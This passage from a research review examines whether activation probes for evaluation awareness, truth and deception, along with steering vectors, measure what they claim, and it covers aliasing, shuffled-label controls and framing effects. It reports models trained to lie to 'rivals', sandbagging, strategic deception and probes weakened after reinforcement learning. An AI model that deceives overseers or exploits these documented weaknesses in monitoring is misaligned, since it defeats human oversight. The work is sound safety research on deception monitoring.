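In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking inputs accounted for over 90% of the reasons given. In models of around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and memories of benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose made up about 35%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if a small model does recognise tests by their layout, a probe that tracks layout may be tracking the model's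 own judgement of whether it is being tested.

### Did the four-cell probe learn the source?

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells learned the underlying concept, but it could have learned the source of the prompts instead. Every deployment prompt originally came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did, so the source of a prompt predicts its label perfectly, which is called aliasing. A crossed design separates only the properties it crosses, and this one doesn't cross source with label, so the data can't show which of the two the probe learned.

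The test results can't show it either, because the 20% of prompts that Devbunova held out came from the same sources as the other 80%. The four-cell probe had also trained on rewritten ShareGPT requests labelled as deployment, which the other probe had never seen. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% therefore shows that a linear probe can tell the rewritten requests from real benchmark questions once it has trained on labelled examples of both.

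The MuTual result is the strongest reason to doubt that the probe detects testing. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue and describes these lines as an approximation of a casual test. The opening line of a conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test, yet the probe classified 100% of them as evaluation, most likely because it recognised MuTual.

Both probes also classified as deployment all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used in safety testing. A general detector of testing should arguably have flagged some of these, since they are real evaluation prompts, but a small model might not recognise them as tests. Training the probes without MuTual and then testing them on casual evaluation prompts from another source would be more informative.

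### One method, opposite scaling trends

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, avoided differences in source by using the same task text on both sides of the contrast and changing only the introduction. He wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe deployment, and combined them into 36 framing pairs. For each pair, he built a difference-of-means direction and scored it on the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used.

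The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models and scored each by its distance from chance at the best layer. Across framing pairs, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs below share an evaluation framing, in which human supervisors monitor a trial, and differ only in the deployment framing.

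| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the agent framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the private chat would report that it shrinks. The correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range Noël found with a single design.

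With only four models, correlations can vary widely by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts in half at random and measured the trend separately on each half. Across the 36 framing pairs, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. So each framing pair gives a repeatable trend for these four models, but establishing a trend for models in general would require more models. In two other families, the correlations were also a mix of positive and negative, with 67% positive in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo 2.

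The directions depended heavily on the framing. When Noël built a direction twice from the same framing pair, using different task texts, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68°.

Taking a difference of means cancels the shared task text but keeps every difference between the two introductions. The introduction about monitored trials mentions supervisors and transcripts, while the one about a private chat mentions an ordinary person's day. The directions still partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.375, and Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in the directions to a component that all the framings share. That component might represent testing, or only vocabulary the introductions share.

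### Why more framings help and more test prompts do not

Noël used generalizability theory, which splits the variance of a set of scores into parts due to each choice in the design and to combinations of those choices. For the Qwen2.5 models, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing accounted for much more, meaning that different framings rank the models differently. In the table above, the 7B model scores highest with the agent framing and lowest with the production app.

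The reliability of a comparison between models is the share of the variance in their average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. With $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of test prompts, it is:

$$\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{F}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{E}{kn}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $F$ is the variance from the model-by-framing interaction, $T$ is the variance from the interaction between model and test prompts, and $E$ is the remaining variance. The formula has no term for a framing effect that is the same for every model, because such an effect would not change the ranking.

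Adding test prompts increases $n$ but leaves $F/k$ unchanged. In Noël's data, $F$ was 13.4 times as large as $T$. The next table uses rounded values close to the proportions in his results: 1 for the models, 45 for model and framing, 3 for model and test prompts, and 6 for the remainder.

| Framing pairs | Blocks of test prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.022 |
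| 10 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.57 |

With one framing pair, the comparison is almost worthless even if the test set is unlimited. Noël estimates the limits at 0.021 for unlimited test prompts and 0.541 for unlimited framings, both below the conventional target of 0.80. About nine framings would be enough to reach that target if models differed as much as the published scores imply.

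The 0.8% figure applies to four models from one family, which may represent testing similarly. The model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo 2. But in all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models.

Small technical choices also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens and layers to include. When he added these versions to the analysis, the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

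### What a classifier can learn from words alone

Noël also examined the 400 test prompts with a surface-only classifier. It used only word counts (a "bag of words"), not word order or the model's activations. On prompts left out of its training, it separated testing from deployment with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled.

This happened because the testing half consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment half of real user requests. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, close to the 0.584 that Nguyen and colleagues had found, so their baselines were too weak to reveal the problem.

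The result shows that a direction related only to multiple-choice wording could score well on this test set. It doesn't show that word counts work better than the probe, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of these prompts and the probe was not.

Researchers can directly compare a probe with a classifier that uses only surface features of the text if both are trained on the same labels. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best text-based baseline. Many such baselines use TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight.

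- In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe on datasets that neither had trained on.
- In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets of responses from a Gemma model, within 0.01–0.03 of the probe. For a Llama model the gap was 0.03–0.08.

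The gap for Llama shows only that the probe uses something word counts miss, which could be word order or writing style as easily as sycophancy. The sycophancy researchers take the gap as a sign of structure that the text alone doesn't reveal, but a model computes its activations from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could in principle recover the same information. A near-tie is also ambiguous, because sycophancy itself may involve different words. Testing both classifiers on data with different surface features, as the high-stakes study did to some extent, is more informative than comparing them on data that resembles their training data.

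### Shuffled labels as a floor

A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

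A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because the network learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations a probe is trained on. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested the opposite. The model's activations probably already encoded which word was present, which made the control task's random labels easier to learn.

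A difference-of-means probe has no training step in which to memorise labels, so Noël adapted the idea. In each contrastive pair, he randomly decided which side to subtract from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a_i-b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations from pair $i$, and $s_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The random signs cancel any consistent difference between the sides, so $d$ contains no systematic information about evaluation. Noël repeated this 200 times and scored each direction the same way as the real one. A meaningful probe should score higher than the average of these random directions.

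Arbitrary directions score well above zero for three reasons. A direction gets credit for separating the prompts in either order, the score comes from the best of many layers, and the two halves of the test set differ so much that even arbitrary directions partly separate them. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random direction at only one layer, which makes it a weaker baseline.

Noël compared the floor, which is the score that shuffled directions reached, with the scores Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contained two prompt formats, so Noël ran both. The floors were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below both floors, 0.220 and 0.203. No model scored two standard deviations above its floor with both formats, though one did with one format and two others did with the other.

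Beating the shuffled-label floor would still not show that a probe detects testing. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with format as well as with testing, so a probe that detects only format can easily beat the floor. A control for a known confound such as format has to preserve the confound's link with the labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes two controls of this kind. Its probes predict a property of activations that partly depends on their position in a chain of reasoning. In the first control, all activations from the same position get one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising position. In the second, the researchers shuffle the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

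An equivalent of the first control for Devbunova's data would give each source a random label. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, high accuracy on the real labels would not be evidence that the probe detects testing. The second control would be impossible with this data because all prompts from a given source have the same label.

### What remains after stronger controls

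The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the scores, but by nearly the same amount in small and large models. Subtracting this inflation reduced the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not test the result against shuffled directions without the original contrastive data and new runs on 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

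Even the uncorrected correlation accounts for only 36% of the variance in scores, a loose fit for a law meant to forecast future models. Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the models' scores followed an unusual pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues linked this pattern to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training, but Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the 400 test prompts. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones with half of the framing pairs, so the choice of framing could also have produced the pattern.

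In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave open models Devbunova's four kinds of prompts and asked the models themselves to classify each prompt as a test or not. The best AUROC was 0.622. Two models that had done better on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance because they called nearly everything in benchmark format a test.

The probes in the same study were more robust. Nayan and colleagues trained them on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on rewritten versions of other prompts from the same dataset. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even when the rewrites reduced the accuracy of a model's own answers to below chance. They conclude that the models have an internal representation of testing that does not depend on format. But the two halves of the dataset cover very different subjects, and rewrites that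 preserve meaning also preserve this difference, so the probes could be detecting subject matter. Testing a surface-only classifier on the same rewrites would show whether surface features are enough to match the probes. In a small exploratory analysis of Gemma-3-1B, most of the internal features that differed strongly between the two contexts were related to formatting.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, controlled the training pairs more tightly. The two prompts in each of their 16 pairs had the same task and similar wording, but one said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, the resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did worse. But the benchmark prompts and user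 requests also differed in topic, style and length, any of which could explain the separation. The probe's scores were also almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned being tested, with absolute correlations below 0.19.

None of these studies has a record of whether the model took a particular prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created one by training Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. Some prompts from a dataset produce the symbol and others don't, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

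They tested ten probes built from the original model, before it learned to use the symbol. Four came from contrastive prompts that describe evaluation or deployment, and their median AUROCs across four datasets were only 0.45 to 0.56. The best probe came from cases where the original model had mentioned a test in its reasoning. The table compares it with one of the contrastive probes, with both applied just before the model starts to reason.

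| Dataset | Contrastive prompts | Reasoning that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The high scores on BBH are not good evidence for either probe. Every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

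The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model used it on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so it may mark exam-style questions more than a general suspicion of being tested. But format alone does not determine when the model uses it, because the rate on the same MMLU questions fell to 0.1% when Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not being evaluated. The extra training may also have changed the model's activations enough to make probes from the original version less accurate.

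The score of 0.794 on WildChat is the most promising result for probes in these studies, because all the prompts come from one source and the label reflects the model's own behaviour. But some WildChat users paste in exam questions, and the probe may be detecting those. A surface-only classifier trained to predict the symbol on the same conversations would show how much of the score depends on wording.

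## Can a truth or deception probe be measuring something else entirely?

Developers want a probe that reveals when a model's answer contradicts what the model represents as true. A probe trained on examples labelled true and false may not do this. In most training data, the true answer is also the one the model would normally give, so a probe can learn to detect either whether the answer is true or whether the model would normally give it. The labels may also be wrong when questions are too hard for people to answer reliably.

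### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs in which the same question appears with each of its two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." One answer must be true and the other false, but CCS doesn't need labels for which is which.

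The two sides also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts the activations of each pair into two probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises this loss:

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't identify which group of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave higher accuracy on the test set.

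Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This misled only one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not just detecting the answer that the model was about to give.

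Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it. Let $h$ be any such property, equal to 1 or 0, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term is $[h-h]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training will find it.

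Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. The unsupervised methods they tested, including CCS and PCA, then classified the reviews as positive or negative with only 50% accuracy. PCA identified the added word with high accuracy, and many CCS runs identified it perfectly. A CCS probe that responded to the word alone could not have identified it, because both sides of a pair contain the same word and would get the same score. The activations must also have encoded some combination of the word and the answer.

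In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented an opinion, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they could have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word in the answer. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the added text had not removed the information about the reviews.

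### When contrast-consistent search works

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS works well, the consistency term alone gave 60–70% accuracy, while the confidence term alone gave 81–100%. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. CCS therefore tends to find truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, and its accuracy depends less on logical consistency than its name suggests.

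Schouten and Bloem also developed a method that shows whether a dataset contains more than one prominent contrast. After centring the activations as CCS does, it looks for directions $v$ that make this quantity large:

$$-\sum_i (v\cdot a_i^+)(v\cdot a_i^-)$$

The quantity is large when the two members of a pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. If the pairs isolate one feature, one direction should have a clearly larger value than the rest. In datasets where CCS accuracy varied between runs, several directions had similar values.

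One of these datasets was COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The strongest direction predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time, while the second-strongest did so 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the pairs with the most extreme scores on the strongest direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, the options after "A man cut in front of me in the long line" were "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him."

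Sentiment hardly predicts the correct answer in COPA, so a difference of means between correct and incorrect answers would mostly leave it out. A method without labels can still select sentiment because sentiment varies so much within pairs, just as PCA can select a length difference that averages to zero.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair at random. A note that a character agreed with the solution reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked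 whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient to the model. This explanation fits the results, but they infer salience from the same failures that salience is meant to explain. An independent measure of salience, such as how much the activations vary with each feature, would make the explanation easier to test.

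Unbalanced data can also make truth indistinguishable from the answer word. If every claim in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always true and "No" is always false, so subtracting the average of each group should remove truth along with the word. CCS did get worse in this case, but not when every claim was incorrect, which surprised Canavan and colleagues because the same argument applies.

To control for wording, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS on harmful statements and their negations, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Measures of the probe's consistency got worse for models that had separated the two kinds of statement well. This suggests that the presence of an extra word doesn't fully explain the probe's results. However, the replacement removes the word "not"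 as well as its meaning, so the probe could still have relied on the word itself.

### A game with two indistinguishable labels

Labels let a researcher target truth rather than a more prominent feature, but they don't prevent aliasing, as the ShareGPT prompts showed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied aliasing in truth probes with a simple game.

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt specifies a new code for each trial. In the example below, the bit is 1, K stands for 1 and L stands for 0.

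| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer that the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer that the model actually gives | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Because the letters change from trial to trial, a probe can't find the bit by predicting a particular letter. But truth and action are the same on every ally trial, so a "truth probe" trained only on ally trials gets exactly the same labels as a "prescribed-answer probe". No amount of ally data can show which of the two the probe measures.

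### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

If a researcher fits a probe on ally trials and scores it on rival trials, its AUROCs as a truth probe and as a prescribed-answer probe must add up to 1.

Fitting depends only on the activations and the labels. Both are identical for the two probes, so the fitted weights are identical too, and every rival trial gets a single score $s$. Let $P$ be the set of rival trials whose secret bit is 1 and $N$ the set whose bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is:

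$$A_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so $P$ and $N$ swap roles:

$$A_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_j>s_i]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

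For any two trials, either $s_i$ is higher, $s_j$ is higher, or they are equal. The two brackets therefore always add up to 1, and so do their averages:

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{action}} = 1$$

For example, suppose the two trials whose bit is 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and the two whose bit is 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four ways to pair a trial from each group, the trial whose bit is 1 scores higher in only one, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

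### Fitting the probe on allies and rivals

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. By the identity above, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so its low score for truth does not by itself show that training had taught the model to hide the truth.

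The fix was to train the probe on both ally and rival trials, using the secret bit as the label, so that truth and the prescribed answer no longer matched. The table shows AUROCs for truth on rival trials that neither probe was trained on.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
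| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit, which made them wrong about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the bit, so a probe that tracked only the prescribed answer would have scored near 0. One possible explanation is that the ally-fitted probes respond partly to the bit and partly to the answer the model is about to give. When that answer never changes, only the bit can affect the ranking. Jayabahu did not run the comparison that would test this.

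The result of 1.000 has important limits:

- The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 compared with 350, and some were labelled rival trials. Without a comparison at equal size, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.
- The prompt states the secret bit. The probe may be reading a copy of that text, which says little about whether the model has a belief that it is concealing.
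- A direction that reveals the bit need not influence the answer. Adding the mixed-fitted direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Jayabahu tested whether the probe was just detecting a word in the prompt by using a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe at later layers was not just detecting a word. However, none of the models tested on this version deceived rivals reliably, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

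### Refitting can create an apparent change

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they want to compare. Differences between the results may then come from the probes rather than the activations.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a truth probe on ally trials that used one version. This frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials with the other 14 versions. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the disagreement.

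Comparing models requires both a frozen probe, to test whether the direction it learned still works, and a refitted probe, to test whether any direction does. Directions learned from stated bits had AUROCs as low as 0.282 when the reward-trained Gemma model had to infer the bit, while probes refitted for that task reached 1.000.

### The case that probes do find truth

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their opposites. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, these probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. The two datasets share almost no subject matter or wording, so probes that had learned only the quirks of their training data should have failed on the Spanish statements.

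They also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. In statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France," the likely ending makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. The truth probes must therefore have learned something more than likelihood.

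Adding negated statements to the training data also produced probes that transferred better to other data. A city's name is closely associated with its country's name, so association between the names correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. When the training data includes both kinds, association is a poor guide to the label.

Finally, Marks and Tegmark added the probe directions to the models' activations and measured how far the models' true-or-false judgements moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judges false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities scored 0.77 for making false Spanish statements seem true and 0.90 for making true ones seem false. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19,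 although it classified the statements about as accurately.

The intervention results are weaker evidence than the transfer results, because the difference of means between likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54. True Spanish statements in this dataset tend to be likely ones, which may explain the effect. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed." Their data also don't include deceptive contexts like the rival trials, where a model's answer differs from the truth.

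The layer a probe reads may matter too. In Jayabahu's game, even the ally-fitted probes that inverted at later layers ranked rival trials correctly at earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), as Jayabahu summarises it, found that probes from middle layers usually track the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes track the model's output.

### From instructed deception to spontaneous deception

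Unlike a truth probe, which should detect whether a statement is true, a deception probe should detect that the model is misleading someone. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on pairs with honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu reports that these probes reached AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data, which is strong evidence that training on such pairs can be useful.

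But the label in such pairs is the instruction, not the lie. Suppose half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model answers falsely at rates $d_h$ and $d_d$ respectively. Jayabahu shows that the labels "instructed to deceive" and "answered falsely" then agree on this share of examples:

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

If a model always obeys instructions to be honest or to lie, it lies exactly when told to, so the training data can't separate lying from being told to lie. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered falsely 11.8% of the time under honest instructions and 68.8% under deceptive ones, so its answers matched the instructions about 78.5% of the time, averaged over the two conditions.

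Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on off-policy responses, meaning text that the model did not write itself. They inserted true facts as the model's responses, so none of the training responses were lies. According to Jayabahu, they recognised that their probe partly detects whether a scenario is related to deception. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), also described by Jayabahu, found that probes trained off-policy detected uninstructed deception in one model but failed in another whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

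*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared both kinds of training in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous examples, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to, and a judge model labelled each response. The table shows the best transfer result in each direction.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
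| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. Aliasing is another possible explanation. In the instructed data, the prompt determines the label. In the spontaneous data, a probe applied at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.604, so a probe trained on this data had to use the response. The instructed probes also learned little about the type of deception. In a three-way classification of fabrication, omission and honesty, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

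In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) got weaker transfer with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on role-playing scenarios had AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.874 on three other datasets, with the lowest on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, even when restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most.

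They then searched these directions for a subset that transferred well. Probes that used 8 to 15 directions, with weights still learned only from role-playing data, almost matched probes trained on the target data. The search used labels from the target data, so a developer could not use it to prepare for an unknown kind of deception. But the result shows that the role-playing data contained a useful contrast, which the ordinary probe had mixed with features specific to those scenarios.

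Style alone can cause a similar failure. Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), as Jayabahu describes it, tested probes on a 27-billion-parameter model and found that a change of style reduced the probes' performance to chance. Adding varied styles to the training data restored almost perfect detection.

### Three explanations for a failed probe

A probe may stop working because the model no longer represents the information, because the probe learned the wrong label, or because its training data were too narrow, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

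| Explanation | Original probe | New probe trained on labelled examples of the failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost | AUROC near 0.5 | Also fails | None that changes only the probe |
| Wrong label learned | Reversed where the two labels disagree | Succeeds | Training examples where the labels disagree |
| Training data too narrow | Often weaker, sometimes at chance | Succeeds | More varied examples, with the same labels |

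An AUROC near 0 is evidence that the model still represents the information, because reversing the probe's scores would rank the examples almost perfectly. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, since the probe's direction could be irrelevant to the new data. Even if the new probe fails, the model might still represent the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

It can be hard to tell why a probe failed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and found that deception probes from other domains then had an average AUROC of 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261 across four models. Jayabahu reports that probes trained on the coding domain still worked, so the information had not disappeared. Aliasing could explain an average below 0.5, but the wide spread is also consistent with probes transferring poorly for different reasons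 in different models. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failure.

To tell aliasing from narrow data, a researcher could vary the style and subject of the training examples while making sure the two labels still agree on every example. If this corrects the probe's reversed scores, the original data were probably too narrow. If the scores stay reversed, the researcher needs examples in which the labels disagree, such as confirmed lies. A developer may have no such examples if the model being monitored has never been caught deceiving anyone.

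## What do steering vectors carry besides the intended behaviour?

A confound in a steering vector changes the model's output, because adding the vector to the activations adds the confound too. A confound in a probe makes the probe's scores misleading without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers have found steering vectors that carry answer letters, output labels, topics and the style of a particular kind of text.

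### Answer letters at the extraction token

The two copies of a CAA question end with different answer letters, usually "A" and "B". Researchers record the activation at that letter, so it reflects both the answer the letter stands for and the letter itself.

Let $c$ be the difference that the behaviour makes to the activation, and $\ell$ the difference between an "A" and a "B". When A marks the behaviour, subtracting one copy from the other gives $c + \ell$. When B marks it, the result is $c - \ell$. If A marks the behaviour in a share $p$ of the questions, the average is:

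$$c + (2p-1)\,\ell$$

The steering vector includes the full difference between the answer letters if A always marks the behaviour, but this difference averages out if each letter marks it half the time, so researchers usually assign the letters at random.

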